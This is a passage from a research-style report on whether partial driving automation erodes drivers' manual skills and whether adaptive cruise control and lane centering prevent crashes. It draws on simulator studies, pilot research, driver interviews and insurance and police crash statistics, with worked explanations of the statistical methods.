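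The comparison between the two automated gaps is better evidence, because the researchers varied the order. Drivers cut their own gap by 1.25 seconds after the automation had followed at 0.5 seconds, and by 0.9 seconds after it had followed at 1.5 seconds. The difference is about 6 metres at 40 mph. The cut was also larger when a car was already ahead at takeover. Some drivers may have kept part of the gap the automation left them. Drivers' own accounts of whether their driving had changed did not match what the simulator recorded.

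Both experiments used following gaps so short that most owners would find them alarming, so ordinary ACC probably has a smaller effect. The studies of ACC that Louw and colleagues cite had mixed results. One on real roads found a similar pattern after drivers switched ACC off, while another found that experienced users kept longer gaps.

In Pipkorn's test-track study of steering and speed, the 17 drivers took over and then followed a car that changed lanes to reveal cones, which they had to steer through at about 60 to 70 km/h. None of them crashed, and they began steering slightly earlier after automation than in manual driving, at 3.2 to 3.4 seconds from the cones instead of 3.0. Drivers had responded later in the simulator studies that the researchers compared with their own.

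| Experiment | Measure | Manual driving before automation | Manual driving after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German convoy simulator | Average following gap | 2.7 s | 2.1 s |
| German convoy simulator | Weaving (standard deviation of lane position) | 0.18 m | 0.22 m, with a similar rise in the manual group |
| Leeds simulator | Average following gap | 3.78 s | 2.7 s |
| Gothenburg test track | Highest speed, on average | 18.0 m/s | 18.9 m/s |
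| Gothenburg test track | Peak sideways acceleration, on average | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 to 1.57 m/s² |

The drivers on the track went a little faster and cornered a little harder after using automation. Pipkorn and colleagues think that the car slowed while drivers were finding the pedals, and that they then sped up to catch the car in front. They put the drivers' peak accelerations at 1.2 to 1.3 times those in manual driving, compared with 1.7 to 3 times in earlier simulator studies. Sideways accelerations on the track were far below the roughly 4 m/s² that marks an evasive manoeuvre.

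The timing of the warning may explain much of the difference between the track and simulator results. In the earlier studies, the warning sounded when the hazard appeared, so drivers had to find the controls and avoid a crash at once. On the track, the warning came five to seven seconds before the cones were visible, and nearly everyone was ready by then. Practice may have helped too, because all the drivers had been through the cones twice before using the automation. The results are encouraging for Level 3 systems that warn early, but less so for Level 2 drivers whose first warning is the hazard itself.

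These aftereffects are not yet evidence of lasting skill loss. Participants used the automation for only about 5 to 20 minutes at a time, which is hardly long enough to lose a skill. In the convoy experiment, the change in following gaps wore off within minutes. Drivers also largely choose their following gap, so someone who drives closer to the car in front may still brake and steer as well as ever.

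To find lasting skill loss, researchers would have to test people's manual driving before and after months of regularly using automation, and compare them with similar people who drove manually throughout. They would also have to let short-lived aftereffects wear off before each test. But those aftereffects can still cause a crash. Someone who switches the automation off at the same motorway exit every evening may follow too closely for the next few minutes each time, without having lost any skill.

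## Do drivers lose their skills over months and years?

Researchers have little direct evidence on whether months or years of partial automation make people worse drivers. They have mainly drivers' own accounts and simulator experiments lasting a week or less. The evidence on airline pilots is better. Pilots with little recent practice fly less precisely by hand, and they have more serious trouble navigating and diagnosing faults without the computers that normally help them. But drivers differ from pilots in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger.

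### Handling, hazard perception and judgment

Vehicle handling means steering, braking and accelerating smoothly and by the right amount. Hazard perception means noticing early that something may go wrong, for example that a child may follow a ball into the road. Judgment means deciding how to respond to a hazard and making less urgent choices, such as how large a gap to leave or whether there is time to overtake.

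Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering take over most of the handling and some of the judgment, but leave hazard perception to the driver. Drivers who watch the road closely still practise it, though they get less feedback because the car often responds before they act on their own predictions. They get no practice while looking at a phone. Whether hazard perception fades therefore depends partly on how closely drivers watch the road.

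De-skilling covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. Someone who used adaptive cruise control for five years after driving without it for twenty might misjudge how hard to brake, and so might someone who has used it since passing the driving test. The two could get the same score in a braking test, but the first would probably recover the skill with a little practice, while the second would be learning it for the first time.

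A changed habit can look like a lost skill. A driver whose car shows a light when another vehicle is in the blind spot may stop looking over their shoulder. In a car without the light, they can still look but may forget to, which is as dangerous in the moment as having lost the skill. A reminder could fix this habit, though it would not restore a lost skill.

### Which skills fade fastest

Unused skills fade at different rates. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that people lose skill faster on cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. It also cites a later review of safety-critical professions, which found that retention depends on initial training, refresher practice and task complexity.

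In a classic experiment from 1971, pilots kept their physical skills better than their cognitive ones. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained the pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying, as Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

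Aviation rules reflect this difference. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual flight rules, as long as they carry no passengers. They can go no longer than six months if they want to fly under instrument rules, which demand more thinking.

These findings suggest that drivers should keep basic steering and braking skills longest, but the pilots' tasks are only loosely comparable to driving. The pilots had to remember sequences of steps and work things out, whereas an experienced driver recognises many hazards at a glance. Steering at 70 mph is also a physical task that demands accuracy, so the general findings support conflicting predictions about how well the skill lasts. If Bainbridge was right that fine timing suffers most from disuse, a driver could keep the basic ability to steer but lose some precision.

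### How much practice is left

How much people still drive manually depends heavily on the type of system. For example, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year, 40% of them on highways, would still drive 8,160 miles manually if partial automation handled 80% of the highway miles. If a point-to-point system handled 90% of all miles, the same driver would drive only 1,200 miles manually.

| Illustrative miles per year | No automation | Highway system | Point-to-point system |
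|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 0 | 3,840 | 10,800 |
| Manual, all roads | 12,000 | 8,160 | 1,200 |
| Manual, highways only | 4,800 | 960 | 480 |

The last figure assumes that the driver uses the point-to-point system equally on highways and other roads. The highway system reduces the driver's total manual miles by only about a third, but it reduces manual highway driving by four-fifths, from 80 hours a year to 16 at 60 mph. The driver then gets much less practice at merging or judging how fast the car is approaching a distant queue.

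Miles are only a rough measure of practice. Gan and Gan, who write about people checking the work of AI, reason that future skill equals whatever survives of today's skill plus whatever new practice adds. With invented numbers for a driver, this might be:

skill next year = 0.9 × skill this year + gain from practice

Suppose a driver's skill starts at 100 and fades by 10% a year, and 12,000 miles of manual driving a year add 10 points, enough to replace the loss. If the gain were proportional to mileage, driving only 1,200 miles a year manually would add 1 point, and skill would fall to about 63 after five years. But the first hour of practice in a month probably does more good than the twentieth. If 1,200 miles added 8 points, skill would still be about 92 after five years. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much skill a small amount of practice maintains, as well as on mileage.

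It also matters which miles people drive themselves. Drivers who use automation less in difficult conditions, as the Utah commuters did, mainly hand over the easy miles, from which they probably learn less. A point-to-point system that can handle heavy traffic could take over the difficult miles too.

Drivers who use automation get less practice at manoeuvres that were already rare. A driver who has to brake hard once every 2,000 manual miles does it six times a year when driving 12,000 miles manually, but only once every 20 months when driving 1,200 manual miles a year. Drivers supervising the automation may also have to brake hard when it fails, but by then they already need the skill.

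### What drivers report

People who return to driving after a long break provide a natural test of how disuse affects skill. *Driver Questionniares*, from the SECAN-Lab research group in Luxembourg, sets out a plan to compare them with frequent drivers to learn which driving skills disappear and how long that takes. The researchers adapted two established questionnaires in which drivers report their own behaviour and rate their skills.

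*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Meschtscherjakov and colleagues, 2018) reported an online study in which how well people had first learned to drive seemed to matter more than the skill they had lost since. Some of the same researchers had addressed the question earlier in *You never forget how to drive* (Trösterer and colleagues, 2016).

The result fits the research on pilots, in which well-learned physical skills lasted. But online questionnaires do not measure how well people drive, and some people who returned to driving and found they had become bad at it may have given up again and never responded. A break from driving also differs from years of supervising automation. Someone who has not driven for five years knows it and will probably be careful at first, while someone who has sat behind the wheel every day may feel fully in practice.

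Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone for about an hour each. The drivers had owned their current cars for 2.3 years on average. Each car had at least three features from a list that ran from rear-view cameras to ACC and lane centering, though some drivers had hardly used these features.

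Several drivers described a loss of skill or confidence, mostly in parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse into a space properly when the garage lent her a car without a camera. Another driver couldn't imagine parking without a camera. A third borrowed a son's car, forgot that it had no parking sensors, and braked just short of a pole.

Some of these accounts describe habits rather than lost skills. The driver who nearly hit the pole was waiting for a beep. Another was used to blind-spot indicators and, when driving other cars, tended to assume the next lane was clear because no light had come on. Both could presumably still have checked for themselves if they had remembered to.

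Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios worry that similar losses could spread to other driving skills as the technology spreads. Parking aids are weak evidence for that, partly because nobody tested these drivers' parking. A rear-view camera also only gives drivers information while they steer, whereas lane centering does the steering. And a camera can change how people park by giving them a better view, so someone who struggles without it may never have parked as well before having one.

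The interviewers asked how people's use of the systems had changed and about advantages and disadvantages, but had no set question about skill. People raised the subject themselves, which makes their comments more interesting, but without a set question the interviews can't show how common the problem is. In the Leeds simulator study, drivers' accounts of whether their driving had changed did not match the recordings, which is a good reason to be cautious about self-reports, whether drivers report a change or not.

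### What researchers have measured

The most relevant measurements come from a Seattle experiment, reported in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018), in which 48 people completed eight simulator drives on three days within a week. Thirty drove manually for two drives, used a lane keeping system for the next four (about 80 minutes in all), and drove manually for the last two. The other 18 drove manually throughout. Everyone did touchscreen tasks, such as finding a contact or changing the temperature, in all but the first and last drives.

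While the system was on, it cut the car's weaving within the lane by about two-thirds. After Miller withdrew it, drivers weaved more than they had before using it. Her estimates imply about 28% more weaving in the seventh drive than in the second, relative to the change in the manual group. Both drives included touchscreen tasks. Weaving was also about 20% worse in the eighth drive than in the first, again relative to the manual group, with no tasks in either drive.

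Drivers also kept a shorter time to collision after using the system, although the system did not control speed. Relative to the manual group, their time to collision was about a third shorter in the seventh drive than in the second. By the eighth drive, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Longer glances at the touchscreen may explain much of the result. Before drivers used the system, 21.7% of their glances at the touchscreen lasted more than two seconds. Afterwards, 35.5% did, while the share in the manual group stayed at about 19%. Drivers seem to have got used to looking away for longer while the car steered, and to have continued when they had to steer themselves. A car drifts farther during a long glance, so they could have weaved more without losing any ability to steer.

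That explanation doesn't cover the eighth drive, when drivers had no touchscreen tasks but still weaved more, although this difference is only just statistically significant. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite the published version of this experiment, by Miller and Linda Ng Boyle, as evidence of a decline in manual control skills. People did drive worse shortly after using the system, but 80 minutes is too short to tell whether they had lost a skill, and Miller did not test them again weeks later.

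Drivers in a Nottingham study got better over five days. For *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people drive a simulated 30-minute commute daily from Monday to Friday. A Level 3 system drove for about 20 minutes in the middle of each trip while they used their phones, read or worked. The researchers then measured how well people kept their lane in the first ten seconds after taking over.

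On Monday, the car drifted more than two metres to the left on average and was still outside its lane after ten seconds. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers needed about eight seconds to return to the lane. By Thursday and Friday, they stayed within it. They did best on Thursday, when bad weather forced an emergency takeover with only ten seconds' notice, possibly because the alarm made them concentrate.

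These drivers were learning how to take over, and probably also how to steer the simulator. Without a group that drove manually all week, the researchers could not separate the two. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road while the automation was on also fell, from about a third on Monday to less than a fifth on Friday. So people can get better at the mechanics of a takeover while paying less attention to the road. Neither change shows whether these drivers got better or worse at ordinary driving.

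| Study | Type of evidence | Exposure | Comparison group | Value as evidence about lasting skill loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People returning to driving | Self-report | A long break, without automation | Frequent drivers, according to the plan | Low: tests disuse, not supervision |
| Australian interviews | Self-report | 2.3 years with the current car, on average | None | Low: useful for finding out what to test |
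| Seattle simulator | Measured driving | About 80 minutes within a week | 18 manual drivers | Low, but good evidence of short-term effects |
| Nottingham simulator | Measured takeovers | About 100 minutes over five days | None | Very low: covers ten seconds after each takeover |

The two studies with long exposure rely on self-report, and the two that measured driving lasted a week or less. De Winter and colleagues noted a shortage of experimental evidence for de-skilling, but this may be because too few studies have measured driving over long periods, rather than because de-skilling does not occur.

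### What happened to pilots

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had about 17,800 flying hours each on average, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows pilots which way to steer.)

Most of the pilots could still fly by hand. Without either aid, they strayed off course in only one of 48 course assignments during the arrival. They controlled speed less reliably, drifting by more than 10 knots in 15% of assignments during the arrival, compared with 8% on autopilot, though that difference could be due to chance. After an abandoned landing, when a lot happens at once, speed errors reached 38% in one of the hand-flown conditions.

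The pilots did much worse at navigation. When Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the route and displays it on a map, only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step.

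The researchers also made instruments fail with the automatic warnings switched off. Pilots nearly always noticed a problem but often didn't identify it in time. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude, and 15 set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings were false.

All 16 pilots once had considerable training with the older navigation equipment, and none of them still practised with it. This suggests that they lost the skill, but the experiment had no earlier test for comparison. Pilots also normally have a colleague who points out mistakes, but the copilot in the simulator was told not to.

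Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (the correlation was 0.56). One explanation is that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does. If so, drivers who watch the road attentively might keep their hazard perception even if they rarely steer. Another possible explanation is that easily distracted people navigate badly whether or not they have used automation for years.

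Other studies found more decay in hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found that recent hand-flying mattered more to pilots' manual skill than long-term experience, particularly for keeping the right speed. An examiner judged that many of the pilots in the study flew poorly by hand. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

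These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can lose precision without making errors large enough to matter in operation. Casner and colleagues counted only such errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann used a more sensitive test, measuring how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline made excessive back-and-forth rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach, a possible sign of lost precision. Bainbridge described similar overcorrection in operators who were out of practice, but the airline's figure does not show that its pilots had once done better.

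### Why pilots are an imperfect guide

Pilots start with better training than drivers and have to keep practicing. According to Gan and Gan, American airline pilots can fly passengers only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Most drivers pass one test and need no proof of recent practice. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying assumes pilots master those skills first, and might not hold if initial training were weaker. On these grounds, drivers should lose more skill than pilots.

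Drivers get more manual practice than airline pilots do. A long-haul pilot may land only a few times a month, while someone whose car automates only highway driving still drives manually on most trips. Steering a car is also easier than flying a jet on instruments, and most owners had years of practice before they bought their first automated system. But a driver who uses a point-to-point system for nearly everything gets much less practice, more like the long-haul pilot.

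The pilot studies also tested different tasks from those in driving. They covered precise flying, navigation and fault diagnosis, but not noticing hazards such as a cyclist behind a parked van. Doctors who look for growths during a colonoscopy may be a closer comparison. Gan and Gan describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors spot these growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found a growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

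This result is worrying for drivers because a doctor's task of spotting something rare in a moving image resembles hazard perception. But the study was observational, and the result could have arisen without any loss of skill if doctors made less effort in procedures without AI or saw different patients. Drivers also look out for hazards when they walk, cycle or ride as passengers.

### People who learn to drive with automation

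Partial automation probably puts new drivers' skills at greater risk than experienced drivers' skills. The 1971 pilot experiment, Casner's results and the study of people returning to driving all suggest that learning a skill well at the start protects it later. Someone who uses partial automation from the start may never learn to drive well enough to have that protection.

After ten years at 12,000 miles a year, an ordinary driver has 120,000 miles of manual experience. A new driver who uses a point-to-point system for 90% of those miles would have 12,000, as much as the ordinary driver had after one year. A new driver who uses the highway system would need five years to get the manual highway practice that others get in one.

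The interviews offer mostly one participant's opinion on long-term skill loss. The participant told Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios that it is "important to learn to drive without the systems" to understand what to do without them. Many driving instructors would probably agree, but this opinion is a prediction about other people.

Automation might also help new drivers. Beginners who have to think about steering have little attention left for anything else, so a system that kept them in their lane and at a sensible distance could help them learn to read traffic. Whether it did would depend on how they used the spare attention. Beginners also need to learn what a car does when they brake late or enter a bend too fast, and they can't learn that if the system always prevents both.

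A study of how automation affects new drivers' skills would have to compare new drivers who use it with new drivers who don't. Comparing new drivers with experienced owners would not work, because beginners drive worse with or without automation. The two groups should also come from similar families, because families who can afford a car with a good system differ from those who can't in ways that affect how safely their children drive.

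### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of the driving studies above tested the same people's manual driving before and after months of regular automation use, so they can't show whether a typical owner loses any skill, which skills go first, how much manual driving would prevent the loss, or how quickly practice restores it. Hazard perception matters most in a takeover, but it is among the least studied skills because these studies did not test it separately from steering and glances.

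A lasting loss of skill could be hard to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a study that compares two groups once needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a loss of a fifth of a standard deviation would therefore take about 400 people per group. Testing everyone before and after would reduce that number, but researchers would still have to follow them for a year or more. People who use automation most may also be those who like driving least or find it hardest, so researchers who compare heavy users with other owners could wrongly blame automation for weaknesses those drivers already had.

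Professional safety drivers would be easier to track over time than car owners. On September 3, 2026, Uber began a service in London with 15 self-driving cars, each with a person in the driver's seat who must take over if necessary. A commentary from Bangor University applied Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to these supervisors. They supervise for whole shifts, far more than most owners do, and their employers could test their manual driving before they start and every few months afterwards.

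## Do adaptive cruise control and lane centering prevent crashes?

Researchers have strong evidence that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents crashes, but little evidence that adaptive cruise control (ACC) or lane centering does. Cars with partial automation nearly always have AEB too, and they tend to crash less than cars with neither. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the automation, AEB, or the people who buy such cars.

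### What would count as evidence

The ideal study would compare crashes per mile with and without the system, for the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads. Researchers could come close by giving many people identical cars and disabling the system in a random half.

Such an experiment would have to be enormous, because crashes are rare. In a study by IIHS's Cicchino, Nissan Rogues with AEB ran into the car ahead on a highway about 12 times for every 100 million miles they drove. At that rate, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction would need about 3 billion miles in each group, which is what 250,000 people drive in a year.

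Researchers therefore usually compare cars that have a system with cars that don't. Carmakers' records show which features a car left the factory with, but police reports don't show whether the driver was using them. This dilutes any effect:

reduction among equipped cars = share of driving with the system on × reduction while it is on

*Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) cites data from owners' cars in which Super Cruise was on for about 18% of driving on the roads where it works. If the system cut crashes by 20% while it was on, and the risk was otherwise the same throughout, equipped cars would have only 3.6% fewer crashes on those roads, a difference few studies could detect.

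People who buy an optional system also differ from those who don't. Age alone has a large effect on crash rates. Among the Rogues, drivers under 25 ran into the car ahead about 2.5 times as often per mile, and drivers 65 and over half as often, as drivers aged 25 to 64. And carmakers sell features in packages, so a car with lane centering may also have brighter headlights or a better version of AEB.

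Comparing miles driven with the system on to miles driven with it off avoids the dilution. But drivers tend to switch automation on where driving is easy, so those miles would have fewer crashes even if the system did nothing to prevent them.

### The Nissan and BMW study

Cicchino's study is the most careful attempt to separate the effects of partial automation from those of the emergency features. She searched police crash reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from model years 2013 to 2017, and took their mileage from odometer readings. She counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or unintentionally left its lane.

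She analysed the counts with negative binomial regression, which in this case works roughly like this:

expected crashes = miles driven × base rate × equipment factor × age factor × sex factor × state factor × model-year factor

The regression estimates each factor while holding the others constant. An equipment factor of 0.51 means 49% fewer crashes per mile than in similar cars without the equipment. "Negative binomial" means that the model allows actual counts to vary more around the expected ones than they would by pure chance.

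The table shows rear-end crashes in which the Rogue hit the car ahead. "Slow roads" have speed limits of 35 mph or less. Both rates use the cars' total mileage because the odometer readings didn't show which roads the cars were on.

| Front crash equipment | Highway crashes | Highway crashes per 100 million miles | Adjusted highway reduction (95% confidence interval) | Slow-road crashes per 100 million miles |
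|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 525 | 15.9 | – | 18.1 |
| Warning and AEB | 422 | 11.7 | 49% (29–64%) | 12.0 |
| Warning, AEB and ACC | 107 | 10.7 | 54% (33–69%) | 12.1 |
| Warning, AEB and ProPILOT Assist | 73 | 8.9 | 62% (41–76%) | 6.6 |

Rogues crashed less with each added system, but most of the reduction came with AEB, and the later reductions are much less certain. Compared with AEB alone, Rogues that also had ACC crashed 10% less, with a confidence interval from 31% fewer crashes to 18% more. Those with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centering to ACC, crashed 26% less than those with AEB alone, with an interval from 45% fewer crashes to no difference.

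Cicchino did not attribute the 26% gap to the automation, because the gap was even larger on slow roads, at 43%. Drivers seldom use ProPILOT on residential streets, where its lane centering often doesn't work. Since the cars crashed less even where the system was mostly off, something else about them or their owners was probably responsible.

Headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT left their lane 25% less often on highways than those with lane departure prevention alone, 31% less often on slow roads, and 43% less often on highways in the dark. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. Better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they are unlikely to account for the whole difference. But the night-time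 result is based on only 21 crashes in cars with ProPILOT.

The 62% figure has another weakness. Nissan made AEB standard in 2018, the same year it introduced ProPILOT, so every Rogue without AEB was a 2017 model and every Rogue with ProPILOT was newer. The regression could compare the two groups only indirectly, through cars with AEB alone. The 26% figure is more trustworthy because Nissan sold cars with AEB alone and cars with ProPILOT in both 2018 and 2019.

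The slow-road check doesn't prove that ProPILOT was useless either. If the slow-road result captured everything about these cars and owners except the automation, dividing the highway ratio by the slow-road ratio (0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.3) would imply that ProPILOT increased highway crashes by 30%. But a rough confidence interval for that figure runs from about 17% fewer crashes to twice as many. The calculation also assumes that everyone splits their driving between highways and slow roads in the same way. People who pay for a highway system may well drive more on highways, which would make their highway crash rate look too high and their slow-road rate too low.

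Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes for the BMWs, because BMW had fitted a more capable AEB to cars with ACC and she could not separate the two systems' effects on rear-end crashes. BMWs with partial automation had lane-departure crashes on highways 11% less often than those with lane departure prevention alone, but there were only 72 such crashes. The confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more, so the true effect could be a useful benefit or a modest harm.

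IIHS president David Harkey described partial automation as a convenience feature, like "power windows or heated seats." The comparison fairly reflects how little evidence there is of a safety benefit, but the data don't rule one out. The systems studied were also early, hands-on versions, which Cicchino notes Nissan and BMW have since replaced.

### Insurance claims

Insurers' data cover far more incidents than police reports do. IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied the same Nissans and BMWs in 2021. It looked mainly at property damage liability claims, which pay for damage a driver does to other people's vehicles and property.

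Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer of these claims, and neither ACC nor ProPILOT was associated with any further reduction. BMWs with warning and AEB had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had ACC had 25% fewer. Better AEB may explain that difference, because the AEB on the cars with ACC used a camera as well as radar and worked at all speeds, while on some models without ACC it worked only up to 35 mph. Adding lane centering was not associated with a further reduction.

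HLDI has since studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that cars with warning and AEB alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, while those with the fullest package had 39% fewer. That package includes ACC, but also high-beam assist, lane departure prevention, pedestrian detection and automatic braking in reverse, so the study can't show whether or how much ACC contributed. HLDI thinks automatic braking in reverse contributed a lot, because low-speed bumps in car parks make up most insurance claims.

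Insurance claims include the same car-park bumps, which can hide the effect of a system used on highways. If a feature prevented a tenth of highway crashes, and highway crashes made up a tenth of claims, total claims would fall by only 1%. HLDI's failure to find an effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that these systems don't prevent crashes.

### Counting crashes without counting miles

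Researchers often don't know how far each group of cars has travelled, so they can use one kind of crash as a stand-in for mileage, a method called quasi-induced exposure. To study AEB, they count how often cars hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, and how often another vehicle hits them from behind, which it shouldn't affect. The second count is the stand-in, because the more a group of cars drives in traffic, the more often other vehicles should hit them from behind.

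With invented numbers, the counts might look like this:

| | Cars with AEB | Cars without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 200 | 900 |
| Were hit from behind | 400 | 900 |

The raw counts of cars hitting the vehicle ahead, 200 and 900, are misleading because the cars without AEB evidently did more driving. Cars with AEB hit someone once for every two times they were hit, and cars without it hit someone as often as they were hit. The estimated effect is:

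(200 ÷ 400) ÷ (900 ÷ 900) = 0.5, or a 50% reduction

The method works only if the feature does not change how often the comparison crashes happen. If AEB makes cars stop so abruptly that more drivers run into them, the method will overstate AEB's benefit. It will understate the benefit of ACC if fewer drivers run into cars with ACC because those cars slow more smoothly.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) applied this method to 98 million American vehicles from nine carmakers, using crash reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times. For cars without it, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350. Those totals imply that AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 58%. After adjusting for drivers, roads, weather and the age and type of car, PARTS estimated a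 49% reduction, with an interval from 48% to 50%.

The adjustment made a much bigger difference for lane centering. PARTS compared cars that had lane centering, lane departure prevention and a lane warning with cars that had none of them, and counted crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The estimated reduction was 40% from the raw counts but only 4% after adjustment, with an interval from 1% to 8%. Nearly all of the apparent benefit came from other differences between the groups, such as who was driving and how new the cars were.

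Cars with lane departure prevention but no lane centering did about as well, with a 5% reduction. Cars with lane centering also showed the smallest benefit on roads with speed limits of 65 mph and above, where drivers presumably use it most. PARTS found the speed-limit results hard to interpret, partly because it did not know the cars' speeds or the condition of the lane markings.

PARTS's follow-up study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), examined whether the features prevent injuries. The table gives the estimated reduction in the type of crash each feature addresses. "Injury" means a moderate or worse injury.

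| Equipment | All crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal or serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Lane departure prevention | 5% | 9% | No significant reduction |
| Lane departure prevention and lane centering | 4% | 11% | 12% |

The bottom right-hand figure is the most favourable result for lane centering in this research. It is only just statistically significant, with an interval from 1% to 21%, and it doesn't show that centering was better than departure prevention alone. For injury crashes, where both estimates are more precise, the intervals overlap almost completely (5–13% without centering and 5–16% with it). Drivers may also have had lane centering switched off in most of these crashes, which would hide any effect.

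### The newest large study

In May 2026, researchers at UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, published a study of about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. They matched the vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states and again used quasi-induced exposure. AEB reduced injury crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead by 57%. Lane Keep Assist, GM's name for lane departure prevention, reduced injury crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by 14%. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced injury crashes involving pedestrians by 35%.

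These are emergency features, and the driver still does the driving. But people often call both these features and partial automation "driver assistance", so someone who reads that driver assistance more than halves rear-end injury crashes could reasonably, but wrongly, take it as a reason to let the car steer.

GM supplied the equipment records and has an interest in the result, though UMTRI made the estimates. The AEB figure is close to the 55% that PARTS found across nine carmakers, including GM. UMTRI's 14% for lane departure prevention is higher than PARTS's 9%, possibly because UMTRI studied newer cars.

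Studies of this kind will get harder to do. GM fits AEB and Lane Keep Assist as standard even on models that cost less than $30,000, so researchers have fewer and fewer similar new cars without them for comparison. This is why PARTS had to make a special correction for models from 2020 onward. Partial automation is still often optional, so researchers have more cars to compare, but the people who choose it may differ from those who don't.

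### The case that partial automation helps

Cicchino cites simulator and road studies in which drivers using ACC kept longer gaps, tailgated less, braked harshly less often and changed lanes less. A longer gap gives the driver more time to react if the car ahead brakes hard. If both cars brake equally hard, the following car avoids a crash only if the gap, measured in seconds, is longer than its driver's reaction time. A driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds will hit the car ahead from a gap of 1 second, but not from a gap of 1.5 seconds.

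However, in several simulator studies, people using ACC reacted more slowly to emergencies, which would use up some of the extra gap. AEB also already prevents about half of these rear-end crashes, so ACC can reduce the total only by preventing some of the rest, or by keeping the car out of situations that AEB can't resolve, such as those at very high speed.

LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) studied Cadillac drivers on ordinary trips. Under similar conditions, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving or with ACC alone. This is encouraging if hard braking is a sign of near misses. But a driver who sees trouble coming may switch Super Cruise off first, and any hard braking then counts as manual. Matching the conditions doesn't remove this problem, because what the driver has just noticed is harder to match than weather and traffic.

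Leslie and colleagues compared crashes of Cadillacs that had Super Cruise with crashes of similar Cadillacs that lacked it but had the same emergency features. This largely separates the effect of Super Cruise from the effect of those features. They found no detectable difference in crash risk, but their data from 12 states included only 18 crashes of a usable type that involved cars with Super Cruise on suitable roads.

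They also used GM's data to check whether Super Cruise had been on. Of eight relevant crashes with a known status, it had been on at or around the time of one. Owners used it for about 18% of their driving on these roads, so one or two would be expected if it had no effect on crash risk. If Super Cruise halved the risk of a crash while it was on, researchers would need roughly 150 such crashes to have a good chance of detecting the reduction. The approach is promising because it uses records of when the system was on, but it needs data from many more cars.

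### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla makes the boldest claims for a supervised system. In its 2025 impact report, it said that cars using its driver assistance had one-eighth as many major collisions as the American average, and one-seventh as many minor ones, over more than 17 billion kilometres. IT之家's *特斯拉2025报告* (2026) reported these figures in July. Tesla's claims vary between announcements, and Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports its claim that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is ten times safer than human drivers.

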